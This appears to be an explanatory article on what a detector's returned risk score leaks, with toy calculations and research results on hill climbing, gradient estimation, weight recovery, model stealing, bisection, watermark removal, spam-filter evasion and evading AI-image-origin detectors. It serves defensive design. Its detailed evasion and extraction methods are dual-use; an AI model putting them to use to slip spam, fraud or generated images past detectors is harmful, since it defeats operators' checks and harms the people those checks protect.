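# Exposing a detector's risk score to the client: what returned scores leak and how to limit it

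## What is a risk score, and how does it reach the client?

A *risk score* is a number that a detector assigns to an input, with higher numbers for more suspicious inputs. The detector may be a spam filter, a fraud check on card payments, a bot check on web requests, a face matcher at a login screen, or a tool that looks for watermarks or AI-generated content. Most of these detectors compute the score first, then compare it with a *threshold*, the score at which the decision changes, for example from allow to block. The decision without the score is the *verdict*.

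The people who run a detector have good uses for its risk score, but the score often reaches more parties than they need it to. If the party being checked can see the score, that party can make a small change to the input, resubmit it, and use the rise or fall in the score to work towards an input that passes.

### From input to verdict

A detector first reduces an email or a web request to *features*, a list of measurable facts about it. Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, the documentation of a company that filters traffic for websites, describes a typical system whose features are request headers, session characteristics and browser signals. A model trained on past traffic predicts the probability that a human sent the request, and the system maps that probability onto a scale from 1 to 99. When a request matches a database of known malicious fingerprints, a rules engine assigns it a score of 1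 without using the model.

A risk score need not be a probability. The open-source spam filter SpamAssassin runs a list of tests on each message and reports a total score, which can be negative. Apache SpamAssassin's *What does X-Spam-Status mean?* gives an example of a message that scores 21.6, where 4.0 is enough to count as spam.

Vendors also disagree on which end of the scale indicates risk. A low score from Cloudflare means a bot. Google's widely used bot check also scores likely bots at 0.0 and good interactions at 1.0, according to its documentation, *reCAPTCHA v3*. In the same product family, however, a higher score for text-message fraud means higher risk, according to Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites*. Reversing a scale where low scores indicate risk gives a risk score in the sense above, and the direction doesn't affect what the score leaks.

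### A toy detector

A small invented detector makes the arithmetic visible. It has three features, x1, x2 and x3, which can take any numerical value. One can picture a filter for comments on a website, where x1 measures how many links a comment contains, x2 how closely it repeats earlier comments, and x3 how long the account has existed. The detector multiplies each feature by a weight and adds a constant:

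z = 1.0·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.8·x3 − 1.0

The result z is the *log-odds*: the natural logarithm of the probability that the comment is bad divided by the probability that it is good. Links and repetition push it up, and an older account pulls it down. To get from log-odds back to a probability, the detector applies the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

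It blocks at 0.70 or above.

A comment with x1 = 2, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0 has z = 2.0 + 0.5 − 0 − 1.0 = 1.5. Since e^(−1.5) is about 0.223, the score is 1/1.223, or about 0.818, and the detector blocks the comment. The threshold score of 0.70 corresponds to log-odds of z = ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.847, so the detector blocks a comment exactly when z is at least that value.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | Log-odds z | Score | Verdict |
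|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.818 | block |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.731 | block |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.668 | allow |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.269 | allow |

### Why operators want the number

Operators keep the score after comparing it with the blocking threshold because borderline cases deserve different handling from blatant ones. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, written for merchants who take card payments through Stripe, describes a fraud score from 0 to 99. By default, Stripe treats a score of 65 or above as elevated risk and 75 or above as high risk. It blocks high-risk payments and lets elevated-risk ones through, though merchants on some plans can send those to a queue for manual review. A merchant with one reviewer and two hundred flagged payments can rank them by score to decide which to open first.

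Businesses also differ in what a mistake costs them, so they need the score as well as the vendor's verdict to set their own thresholds. A seller of gift cards, for example, may be more willing than a seller of sofas to turn away some honest buyers. According to Stripe's *Supported attributes*, merchants can write rules on the numeric score and change the default thresholds. Google advises site owners to first run reCAPTCHA v3 without acting on its scores, then choose a threshold based on the scores of their real traffic, with 0.5 as the starting point.

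When a detector stops a good customer, somebody also has to find out why. Stripe shows merchants the reasons behind a payment's score and lets them exempt a payment method or email address from future blocks. Google Cloud attaches reason codes to some scores, such as higher than normal traffic from the source or an interaction that looks automated. These reasons would be at least as useful to someone trying to get past the detector.

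### The customer and the visitor

All of these uses belong to the *customer*, the business that runs the site and buys or installs the detector. The *visitor* is the person or program the detector examines, such as a payer, a commenter or the sender of an email. Much confusion about whether a service "returns the score" comes from failing to distinguish the two, since a service can return detailed scores to every customer and nothing to any visitor.

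In the context of probing, a *client* is any party or software outside the operator's control that submits inputs and receives answers. A visitor's browser is a client even when it runs the site's own code, because the visitor can read whatever the browser receives. A *query* is one input and its answer, and a *prober* is a client that submits inputs to learn how the detector behaves. The distinction between customers and visitors depends on the vendor's sign-up process, because a prober who opens a customer account can see what customers see.

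reCAPTCHA v3 keeps the two apart by its route of delivery. Code on the web page obtains a token, which the browser passes to the site's own server. That server submits the token to Google and gets back a reply containing the score. The number travels from server to server, and the browser handles only the token.

Fingerprint, a company that identifies returning browsers for fraud prevention, offers several ways to deliver its results. In one, Fingerprint gives the browser only an event number, which the site's server uses to fetch the result. A setting in Fingerprint's *Zero Trust Mode* enforces this by withholding the visitor's identifier from the browser. Another, in Fingerprint's *Sealed Client Results*, encrypts the whole result and sends it through the browser, which saves the site's server a separate request. The visitor cannot read the result as long as the key stays on the server,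 and Fingerprint warns developers never to decrypt it in the browser.

This kind of encryption protects the result only until it reaches the site's server. In Fingerprint's Go sample code, a comment after the decryption step suggests that the developer might "send it back to the frontend", which would expose the decrypted result to the client. Switching off the key also exposes the result, because encryption stops immediately.

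### Routes of exposure

The most obvious leak is therefore a response field containing the score, which either the vendor's software delivers to the browser or app or the customer's own code forwards there. Anyone who inspects the traffic can read the score, even if it never appears on the screen.

Email filters write their findings into the message. Microsoft's *Anti-spam message headers in cloud organizations* lists what the company's filter adds to incoming mail, including a spam confidence level, a bulk complaint level and the filter's verdict. SpamAssassin's header gives more detail, showing the score, the threshold and the names of the tests the message triggered. These headers go to the recipient, so a spammer can read them by sending mail to their own mailbox behind the same filter. In 2019, researchers used scores from the headers of the email filter Proofpoint to train a copy of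 it.

Logs and error messages leak information by accident more often than by design. *CWE-203*, an entry in the public catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the non-profit MITRE, covers any observable difference in behaviour that exposes a system's internal state. Its standard example is a login page that shows "unknown username" in one case and "incorrect password" in another, which confirms which usernames exist. MITRE advises developers to keep detail in error messages to a minimum and, if they move that detail into logs, to consider what happens if an attacker can view them. Stripe similarly advises merchants to show the payer a generic message when it declines a card on suspicion of fraud.

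A difference in treatment is harder to hide than the score itself. Google Cloud recommends that a site ask for a second login factor when the score is bad. A visitor who gets this request learns something about the score, even though the server never sends it. If a site allows, challenges or blocks visitors based on the score, it in effect reveals which of three ranges the score falls in. Google also advises acting behind the scenes, for example by sending risky comments to moderation. This delays the feedback and makes it less certain, though a patient visitor may still notice that the comments never appear.

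Response time can also reveal a hidden score. In *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference*, Biton, Misra and colleagues (2023) studied YOLOv3, a program that finds objects in photographs, with the client receiving only labels. A neural network first proposes many overlapping boxes around each object and discards those with low confidence. A second routine merges the rest. High confidence leaves more boxes to merge, so the routine takes longer, and the response time tracks the hidden confidence. On images with a single object, the rank correlation between the merging time and the number of boxes was 0.83. It rose to 0.90 when they tiled the same picture in a seven-by-seven grid, and it was only slightly lower when they estimated the time over a network connection. They then used the time in place of the missing score and hid objects from the detector with smaller changes to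 the image than a label-only method needed.

That result depends on a component whose running time varies with the input. YOLOv3's neural network took a fixed time for a given image size and leaked nothing this way. The toy detector does the same few sums for every comment, so its timing would reveal little. The main concern is designs that stop early on easy cases. Side channels can also involve signals other than elapsed time. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, describes an attack on language-model servers that identified users' queries with over 90% accuracy from signals that included packet sizes.

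### What a prober is after

An attacker's most common aim is to get one particular input past the detector, such as an email, a payment or a face. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this evasion in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and traces examples against spam filters back to 2004.

A prober may instead want to copy the detector. NIST calls this model extraction. The prober uses the detector's answers to build the copy, called a *surrogate*, usually in order to try thousands of variations on it offline and submit only the promising ones to the detector.

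The remaining aim is to recover secrets behind the detector. NIST lists several versions that target training data, from reconstructing records to establishing whether a given person's record was in the set. The secret can also be something the detector consults while it runs, such as a stored face template, the numerical summary that a matcher compares with each new photograph. *FeatureBleed* (2026) describes a case in which an ordinary remote user sees only the returned label and the response time. From these the user infers a private attribute that the service looked up about somebody else, so the leak harms a third party who may never have dealt with the user.

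### Answers between a full score and silence

A detector's *interface* is what it returns for a query. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (Yao, 2026) studies tools that judge from an image alone whether a camera or an AI system produced it, and compares several interfaces. From most to least detailed, these return a full set of scores, one for each possible label; a single score; a rounded score; or only a yes or no. A rounded score reports a *band*, a range of scores collapsed into one value such as low, medium or high. Another interface adds *abstention*, which lets the detector decline to decide on borderline inputs.

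Researchers divide probing methods into score-based methods, which use the number, and decision-based methods, which use only the verdict. Suppose someone probing the toy detector starts with the comment that scores 0.818 and removes the repetition, so that x2 falls from 1 to 0 and the score drops to 0.731. A prober who sees scores now knows that repetition counts against a comment, and can keep the change and try another. Changing an input step by step and keeping each change that moves the score the desired way is called *hill climbing*. A prober who sees only verdicts gets "block" both times and cannot tell whether the change helped, hurt or did nothing.

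Probing still works when the client sees only the verdict, because a prober can search for the points where it flips, but this usually takes more queries than probing with scores. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes score-based methods as typically needing fewer queries and succeeding more often. This describes typical practice, mostly with image classifiers, and the gap for a given detector depends on its inputs and on how many queries the operator tolerates.

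An operator who must return a score can also add random noise to it. *Fresh noise* is drawn anew for every query, so a prober can repeat a query and average the scores. *Fixed noise* is computed from the input and a secret key, so repeating a query returns the same score every time.

The usual measure of such defences is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempted inputs that get the verdict the prober wanted. Some inputs would have passed without any changes, so in some tests Yao also reports a rate that excludes them. The attacker's strength matters just as much when interpreting the results. An *adaptive prober* knows the defence and changes method to suit it, and NIST notes that the field has a history of defences that seemed sound against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones.

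## What can be learned from the scores a detector returns?

A prober can use returned scores to find an input that passes. If the scores are precise and the detector is simple, a few queries are also enough to work out the detector's weights and rebuild it. Probing methods differ mainly in how much of the information in the score they use.

### Hill climbing

After lowering the toy comment's score from 0.818 to 0.731 by removing the repetition, the prober can keep testing changes. Adding a link raises the score to 0.881, so the prober undoes that change and removes a link instead. The score falls to 0.500 and the comment passes. This takes four queries, including the one that scored the original comment.

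The prober never needed to know how far the score had moved, only whether it had risen or fallen. Javeri and colleagues give the general rule. From the current input x, the prober picks a random direction u and a step size μ, and computes

h = f(x + μu) − f(x)

where f is the quantity the prober wants to lower. If h is negative, the prober moves to x + μu, and otherwise stays at x. For a classifier with many labels, f is usually the probability of the top label minus that of the runner-up. A detector that has only two labels and leans towards "bad" with probability p gives p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. This rises and falls with the risk score, so the prober can simply use the risk score.

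In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) tested this rule on photographs. Their method, SimBA, adds a small change in a random direction and, if the score doesn't fall, tries subtracting it instead. It never uses the same direction twice. Each update took between 1.4 and 1.5 queries on average. They ran SimBA on 1,000 photographs that a standard image classifier had labelled correctly, and it changed the label on 98.6% of them, with an average of 1,665 queries. The median was 944, because a minority of images needed many more queries and raised the average.

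The choice of directions affects how many queries the attack needs. When Guo and colleagues changed single pixels, 73% of the random directions lowered the score when either added or subtracted. When they used broad, low-frequency patterns spread over the whole image, 98% did. The median fell to 582 queries, but the success rate also fell slightly, to 97.8%, because some images had no solution among the broad patterns. *Square Attack* (2019) also keeps only the changes that help, but it changes square patches of the image.

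Guo and colleagues also found that SimBA could work with an incomplete list of scores. They tried it on the 2019 version of Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service that returned probabilities for only its top labels. They therefore lowered the highest probability among the original top three labels until none of the three was returned. This worked on 70% of 50 images within 5,000 calls, which cost $7.50 at the time.

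In theory, a prober loses little by ignoring the size of each change in the score. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (Richtárik and Mahran, 2026) studies smooth, bowl-shaped functions of d inputs, where each query reveals only which of two points has the lower value. Its method finds a point whose value is close to the lowest in roughly d·√A comparisons, where A grows with the accuracy required. Over a wide range of accuracies, methods that see the exact values need about as many queries, apart from logarithmic factors. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) had earlier found the same convergence rate for comparisons as for noisy values.

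Real detectors are rarely bowl-shaped, so these theorems guarantee nothing about them. But one observation behind the theorems holds for any detector: changing the scale of the scores without changing their order leaves every comparison the same. An operator who replaces a probability with log-odds, or with an unexplained number from an internal scale, therefore gives a hill climber the same help. A verdict doesn't give this help because it never ranks one blocked comment against another.

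Hill climbing can also get stuck. Yao ran a score-guided random search against a simple image-origin detector, and 34% of attempts succeeded with 128 queries and 41% with 512. Allowing 7,200 queries brought no further successes. Against a slightly more complex detector, the success rate rose slowly from 16% to 31% over the same range.

### Gradient estimation

A prober who uses the size of the changes can estimate the *gradient*, the list of slopes that shows how fast the score rises as each input number increases. Stepping against the gradient lowers the score fastest. The prober can't compute it directly without access to the detector's internals, but can estimate it by averaging this quantity over many random directions u:

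[f(x + μu) − f(x)]/μ · u

Here x is the current input, written as a list of d numbers, and f(x) is its score. The direction u is also a list of d numbers, drawn at random by the prober, typically from a bell curve centred on zero. The small number μ sets how far to move along u. The fraction is the slope along u. Multiplying it by u moves the estimate towards u if the score rose and away from u if it fell. The prober needs one query for each direction and one for f(x).

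An estimate from a single direction can be badly wrong. For the toy comment that scores 0.818, the true gradient is (0.149, 0.075, −0.119). Suppose the prober draws u = (1, −1, 0.5). The effects of the three features nearly cancel, so the slope along u is only 0.015 and the estimate is (0.015, −0.015, 0.007). This is far too small and has the wrong sign for both repetition and account age. The estimates converge to the true gradient only when averaged over many directions.

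The number of directions needed grows with d because each one gives the slope along only one line. Ma and Huang (2025), in *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization*, put the variance of a one-direction estimate at about d times the squared length of the gradient, if the step is small. Averaging over m directions divides this variance by m, so the prober must increase m in proportion to d to keep the same relative accuracy. The best achievable query count for the whole search is also proportional to d, and halving the slope at which the search may stop multiplies that count by sixteen.

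The step size introduces a separate error. If the prober moves x1 from 2.0 to 2.1, the toy score rises by 0.0144, giving an estimated slope of 0.144. The true slope is 0.149, and the estimate is off because the logistic curve bends over that distance. A smaller step size μ reduces the error and has no drawback when the scores are exact. Ma and Huang show that a prober can remove the bias entirely by combining steps of different sizes.

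A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so measuring its gradient one number at a time would take over 150,000 queries for a single step. Probers need far fewer because a rough estimate is enough. In the comparison by Guo and colleagues, one gradient-estimation method averaged 28,174 queries for a complete attack, with 85.4% success. Another, which reuses earlier estimates and exploits the similarity of neighbouring pixels, averaged 5,251 with 80.5% success. SimBA averaged 1,665 queries, fewer than either. Their explanation is that the exact direction of travel matters little when the decision boundary is close.

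Hill climbing also takes more queries as inputs get larger. On the harder task of forcing one particular label, SimBA averaged 7,899 queries on large photographs and 322 on images of 32 by 32 pixels. The classifiers and the number of labels also differed, so size can't explain the whole gap. For a designer, the relevant d is the number of input values a prober can vary. A fraud check that examines twenty adjustable fields has a very small d compared with these images, even if its model is large.

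### Recovering the weights

The search methods above find one passing input at a time, and the prober has to start again for the next. If the prober knows the detector's mathematical form, they can instead treat each score as an equation and solve for the weights.

Recovering the toy detector's weights takes four queries. The prober submits a comment with every feature at zero, then three more, each with a different feature set to 1 and the rest at zero. The prober converts each returned score s to log-odds with ln(s/(1 − s)), which undoes the logistic function. Because the log-odds are a weighted sum, subtracting the first query's log-odds from those of each later query gives the weight of the feature that was set to 1.

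| Input (x1, x2, x3) | Returned score | Log-odds | Minus the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.269 | −1.000 | (this is the constant) |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.500 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.378 | −0.498 | 0.502 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.142 | −1.799 | −0.799 |

The detector's true weights are 1.0, 0.5 and −0.8, and its constant is −1.0. Using scores with three decimals, the prober has recovered all four values to within about 0.002 and can now score any comment offline. Hill climbing used the same number of queries to find one comment that passes the detector.

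The scores don't show where the decision changes, so the prober still has to find the threshold from verdicts. Knowing the weights makes this easy. Suppose a comment scoring 0.731 was blocked and one scoring 0.668 was allowed. The threshold lies between them, and the prober can build a comment with any score in that range. Repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the threshold narrows the gap to under 0.001 in six queries. A prober who only wants to pass can skip this step and aim for a very low score.

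An attacker may need fewer than four queries if the detector returns certain kinds of explanation with the score. Some explanation tools report the gradient itself, to show which features mattered. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks through such explanations, notes that one gradient query reveals the whole weight vector of a linear model. It also covers an experiment by Milli and colleagues in which a copy of a small network for recognising handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned labels. The reason codes that fraud vendors attach to scores are much coarser than a gradient, but a designer who plans to return numerical feature contributions should treat this as releasing the weights.

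### Copying models from commercial services

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) first showed that this algebra works on commercial prediction services. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML let customers upload data, train a model and query it over the web, and all four returned high-precision confidence values with each label. Tramèr and colleagues attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on these services, not models belonging to other customers. They notified the affected companies in February 2016.

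For logistic regression, the toy detector's type of model, they needed d + 1 queries for d features, one for each weight and one for the constant. Random inputs work as well as those in the table above, and since no query depends on an earlier answer, the prober can send them all in one batch. In local tests on two-class data sets, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copied models agreed with the originals on every input tested, and their probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. The number of queries did not depend on the amount of training data. One data set had 48,842 records but only 108 features, so copying its model took 109 queries.

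Models with more unknowns take more queries to copy. A five-class logistic model with 530 unknowns took 530 queries to copy perfectly, but each answer contains five probabilities, so 265 queries were enough for 99.96% agreement on test data. A neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units was harder to copy, because its equations have to be solved by a search that can settle on the wrong answer. The network had 2,225 unknowns, and a copy made with 2,225 queries agreed with the original on 98.68% of test inputs. Five times as many queries raised this to 99.96%.

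Decision trees need a different method because they have no smooth formula to solve. A tree sorts each input through a series of yes-or-no tests until it reaches an end point, or leaf, and every input that lands on a leaf gets the same confidence value. A precise confidence value identifies the leaf. Tramèr and colleagues located each test in the tree by varying one feature at a time and noting when the value changed. BigML also accepted inputs with missing fields and returned the result from the point where the tree could go no further, which let them map the tree from the top down. They recovered an exact credit-scoring tree with 26 leaves in 1,150 queries, which took under eleven minutes.

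The Amazon case is the closest to a detector whose features the prober can't set directly. Amazon's service converted raw inputs before scoring them. By default, it sorted each numerical field into bins and gave each bin its own weight. Tramèr and colleagues varied one field until the output jumped, which marked the edge of a bin. Once they had found the edges, they could repeat the conversion offline and solve the equations as before. Copying each of the four models took between 278 and 1,485 queries and cost 3 to 15 US cents.

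They also used a copied model to recover private data. The original was a face recogniser with 412,160 unknown weights, trained on photographs of 40 people. They sent it 41,216 queries, a tenth of the number of weights and too few to determine them. The copy's probabilities still matched the original's to about one part in a thousand, and they used the copy to reconstruct recognisable faces of all 40 people. Reconstructing the faces directly from the original would have taken about 800,000 queries.

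### Deep networks

Many current detectors are deep neural networks, which are harder to copy than the toy example suggests. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, trace the research that followed Tramèr and colleagues. That research concentrates on networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Such a network behaves like a linear model within each small region of its input space. At the border between two regions, one unit switches on or off, and the change in slope there reveals that unit's weights, up to a scaling factor. By 2020, a method based on these changes in slope used a hundred times fewer queries than its predecessor and produced far more accurate copies.

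These methods mostly assume that the client sees the network's raw outputs to many decimal places. Abad and colleagues find that arithmetic precision is a significant source of error, particularly for networks that run in the low-precision formats common in practice. They reduce the error without extra queries by combining all of a network's outputs instead of using one. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) states that numerical outputs help but don't turn exact recovery of a deep network into ordinary linear regression. Several stages of its reconstruction rely on gradients, internal activations and some of the true weights, none of which a score interface would return.

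An operator could take comfort from this if a prober needed the exact weights.

### Why an approximate copy is enough

Yao proves that a prober with a reasonably accurate surrogate can do nearly as well as one with full access to the detector. The theorem uses an acceptance score, which is the detector's confidence that an image belongs to the prober's target class, such as "real photograph". For a two-class detector, this is one minus the risk score, so the prober wants a high acceptance score.

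By Yao's theorem, the edit that the optimiser finds on the surrogate will score at least the best possible acceptance score minus 2ε minus α when the prober submits it to the real detector. The best possible score is the highest that any permitted edit of the image could reach, which a prober with full access would look for. The term ε is the surrogate's largest error on any image the prober could produce by permitted edits, and α is how far the surrogate's score for the optimiser's edit falls below the highest it would give any permitted edit.

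Call the best possible edit B and the edit the prober finds E. The proof has three steps:

1. The surrogate is never wrong by more than ε, so it scores B at no less than B's true score minus ε.
2. The optimiser falls short by at most α, so the surrogate scores E at no less than its score for B minus α.
3. The surrogate may also be wrong about E by up to ε, so E's true score is no less than its surrogate score minus ε.

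The losses add up to 2ε + α for one image, and averaging over many images gives the theorem. If full access would allow an acceptance score of 0.90, a surrogate accurate to 0.01 and an optimiser that loses 0.03 guarantee at least 0.85. Both scores are above a threshold of 0.5, so the difference would not help the operator.

The guarantee's condition is demanding because ε is the surrogate's worst error anywhere in the region the prober can reach, which may be much larger than its average error on ordinary inputs. The theorem also only compares the prober with someone who has full access to the detector, so it doesn't guarantee that the prober will succeed. If no permitted edit could fool the detector, even a perfect surrogate wouldn't help.

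Yao also shows when a small ε is easy to get. Many detectors use a large public network to turn an image into a list of features, then apply a simple set of weights, called a *head*, to that list. If the features are public and the detector returns its full set of probabilities, the log-odds are linear in the unknown weights, as in the toy example, so p well-chosen queries recover the head exactly for p features.

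Small errors in the scores lead to small errors in the copy, provided the queries differ enough from one another. In the toy detector, setting x3 to 1 gave a weight of −0.799 from three-decimal scores. If the prober had set x3 to 0.01, the score would have moved only from 0.269 to 0.267, and the same calculation would have given a weight of −1.02. A prober who can choose inputs freely will avoid this error by spreading them out.

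### The test on an image-origin detector

Yao tested the theory on a detector that classifies images as real photographs or the output of one of two versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The detector was a linear head on public features from CLIP, an image model released by OpenAI. Its accuracy at identifying the exact source was mediocre, at 52% over three classes, but it was reasonable at separating real from generated images, ranking a random generated image as more suspicious than a random real one 89% of the time.

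The simulated prober sent images and received full probability vectors. It converted these to log-odds and solved for the head by least squares. It then edited new images offline to raise the surrogate's score for the target class, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a 0 to 255 scale. Yao then ran the edited images through the real detector.

| Queries | Error in copied scores | Difference from full access | Attack success rate |
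|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.003 | 0.036 | 100% |
| 512 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 100% |
| 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 100% |
| 2,048 | 0.00000007 | 0.003 | 100% |
| 7,200 | 0.00000006 | 0.003 | 100% |

The error drops sharply between 1,024 and 2,048 queries, probably because the prober then has enough independent equations to determine every weight. However, every attack attempt already succeeded with the rough copy from 128 queries, and further queries only brought the scores slightly closer to what full access would give. A query limit just below the number needed for exact recovery would therefore not have stopped any of these attempts.

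Generated images that the prober had edited to look real got an average "real" score of 0.409, higher than the 0.334 average for genuine photographs. In a smaller check on 50 images that the detector had initially classified correctly, it gave all 50 the target label after edits within the same limit on pixel changes, and 45 after much fainter edits with a limit of 2.

Improving the detector's accuracy did not make it safer. After Yao retrained the head, raising accuracy from 52% to 87%, attacks with the faint edits still succeeded at least 97% of the time in every direction tested. Training on attacked images reduced the lowest success rate to 90%, but the larger edits brought it back to 100%.

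These results come from conditions that favoured the prober. The features were public, the models ran locally, and Yao did not test a live commercial service, where account controls or undisclosed preprocessing could hinder probing. The experiments covered small pixel edits but not changes to an image's content. Yao also did not measure the surrogate's worst error over every reachable image, so the experiments illustrate the theorem but do not check its bound numerically.

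A further test used a separate detector, which was trained directly on pixels and returned a single score per query. The prober collected 9,000 scores and built a surrogate on public CLIP features, which the detector didn't use. The prober then edited images using the surrogate, without querying the detector to check whether the edits were working. Of 117 generated images that the detector had caught, 45 (38%) passed as real after editing, while none of 122 real photographs passed as generated. Private features therefore made the surrogate much less useful, though they didn't fully prevent evasion.

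## How much does returning only a verdict protect?

Withholding the score stops a prober from hill climbing, but they can still search for the boundary between blocked and allowed inputs. How much longer this takes than hill climbing depends heavily on how hard it is to find a first input that passes.

### Bisection

Some of the earliest work on this problem concerned watermark detectors. A watermark is a faint pattern that a publisher hides in an image or recording. Proposed copy-protection schemes would have put detectors inside consumer devices. A DVD player, for example, would look for a watermark before playing a disc. A pirate could therefore buy a detector and test altered copies at home. In *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images*, Linnartz and van Dijk (1998) worked out that each test reveals up to one bit of information about the watermark, as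 much as the answer to one yes-or-no question.

A prober learns the most from each verdict by *bisection*. The prober starts with one blocked input and one allowed input and submits the input halfway between them. The boundary must lie between that midpoint and whichever starting input received the opposite verdict, so the prober repeats the test on that half.

The toy detector allows the comment (0, 0, 0) and blocks (2, 1, 0). Position 0 on the line between them is the allowed comment, and position 1 is the blocked one.

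| Query | Position | Comment (x1, x2, x3) | Verdict | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | (1, 0.5, 0) | allow | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | (1.5, 0.75, 0) | block | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | (1.25, 0.625, 0) | allow | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | (1.375, 0.6875, 0) | allow | 0.6875 and 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.71875 | (1.4375, 0.71875, 0) | allow | 0.71875 and 0.75 |

The true boundary is at 0.739, and five verdicts have narrowed its location to 1/32 of the line. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) give the number of queries bisection needs to narrow a starting gap G to at most η as log₂(G/η), rounded up. No other method has a better worst case. Ten queries narrow the gap about a thousandfold, and twenty about a millionfold.

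### From boundary points to weights

A prober can use one boundary point to get one comment through, and several can be enough to work out the detector's weights. Mansour and Tewfik note in *Secure Detection of Public Watermarks with Fractal Decision Boundaries* that d points are enough to determine a flat boundary in d dimensions, while a quadratic boundary requires at least d².

The toy detector has three features and a flat boundary, so three points on the boundary are enough to locate it. Suppose the prober starts from the blocked comment (1, 3, 0) and changes one feature at a time until the verdict flips. The verdict flips when x1 is lowered by 0.653, x2 is lowered by 1.305, or x3 is raised by 0.816. A feature that needs only a small change must have a large weight, so the prober divides 1 by each change to get 1.53, 0.77 and 1.23, then makes the last number negative because x3 had to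 go up. Their ratio is 1.0 to 0.5 to −0.8, which matches the detector's true weights.

The prober can't learn the overall scale from verdicts, and doesn't need it, because doubling the weights, the constant and the log-odds threshold together would leave every decision the same.

Finding all three changes to within 0.001 takes 36 queries, whereas the prober needed four with scores. One query confirms that the detector blocks the original comment, three find one allowed comment in each direction, and the other 32 are bisection steps.

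### The sensitivity attack on watermarks

A common type of watermark detector multiplies each number in the image by the matching number in the secret watermark, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. It is the toy detector on a much larger scale, with the watermark as its weights. A pirate who finds the boundary can therefore work out the watermark and remove it with the smallest possible change to the image.

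The pirate can avoid a full bisection for every number by bringing the image close to the boundary, nudging one number at a time and recording which nudges change the verdict. Combining these nudges then removes the watermark with little visible damage. *On the fundamental tradeoff between watermark detection performance and robustness* (2006) reports that the number of tests needed is generally linear in the size of the signal for a wide class of detectors. Linnartz and van Dijk had proposed a defence in which the detector answers at random near the boundary. Mansour and Tewfik say this multiplies the number of tests but leaves it linear.

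A public contest tested the method. In December 2005 a European research network published three watermarked greyscale photographs and invited people to remove the watermarks while keeping image quality above a set level. Contestants uploaded altered images to a server, which returned a quality score and whether the watermark was still there. They could calculate the score themselves, so the watermark verdict was the only new information.

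In *Lessons from the BOWS Contest*, Westfeld (2006) found that the watermark occupied 12 frequency components in each of 4,096 small blocks, or 49,152 numbers per image. Westfeld's first sensitivity attack produced contradictory results. Of the 4,096 numbers tested, 308 removed the watermark whether raised or lowered, probably because the decoder made the detection boundary irregular. Westfeld then started again from images in which a few large changes removed the watermark, and tested whether spreading the change over one more number still removed it.

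Westfeld made about 100,000 queries per image, roughly two for each number that carried the watermark, despite a daily limit on requests. In the resulting images, no pixel differed from the watermarked original by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, and about 95% of pixels were unchanged.

### Spam filters

A spammer wants to get a message through with as few changes as possible and may not care how the rest of the filter works. Lowd and Meek studied this problem in *Adversarial Learning* (2005) for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features like the toy detector.

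When the features can take any value, their method resembles the toy calculation. It starts with a blocked message and an allowed one, and changes the blocked message's features one by one to match the allowed message's until the verdict flips. It then varies each remaining feature to find its relative weight. Once the spammer knows the weights, the easiest way through is to change only the feature with the most weight per unit of effort.

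Words are harder because a message either contains a word or doesn't, so there is no range to bisect. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. But the spammer doesn't need to know this for every word. Lowd and Meek's second algorithm starts from a message that passes and repeatedly tries to undo changes or replace two changes with one, keeping each revision only if the message still passes. If every change counts equally, the result has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

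They tested this on two filters they had trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. The simulated spammer sent messages to an account behind the filter and saw which ones the filter blocked. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the spammer worked mainly from lists of ordinary English words.

| Filter | Word list | Median words changed | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 25,000 |
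| Naive Bayes | 23,000-word dictionary | 23 | 261,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 10,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000-word dictionary | 10 | 119,000 |

More than half the attacks came within 17% of the smallest possible number of changes. The medians exclude the 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy that could not start because swapping words in the message body never changed the verdict. Lowd and Meek had designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, so they expected a spammer with some knowledge of email to need far fewer queries.

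A spammer who saw precise scores could solve for the weights with one query per word plus one, or about 1,001 queries for the shorter list and 23,001 for the dictionary. By that rough comparison, withholding the score multiplied the number of queries needed by between 5 and 25.

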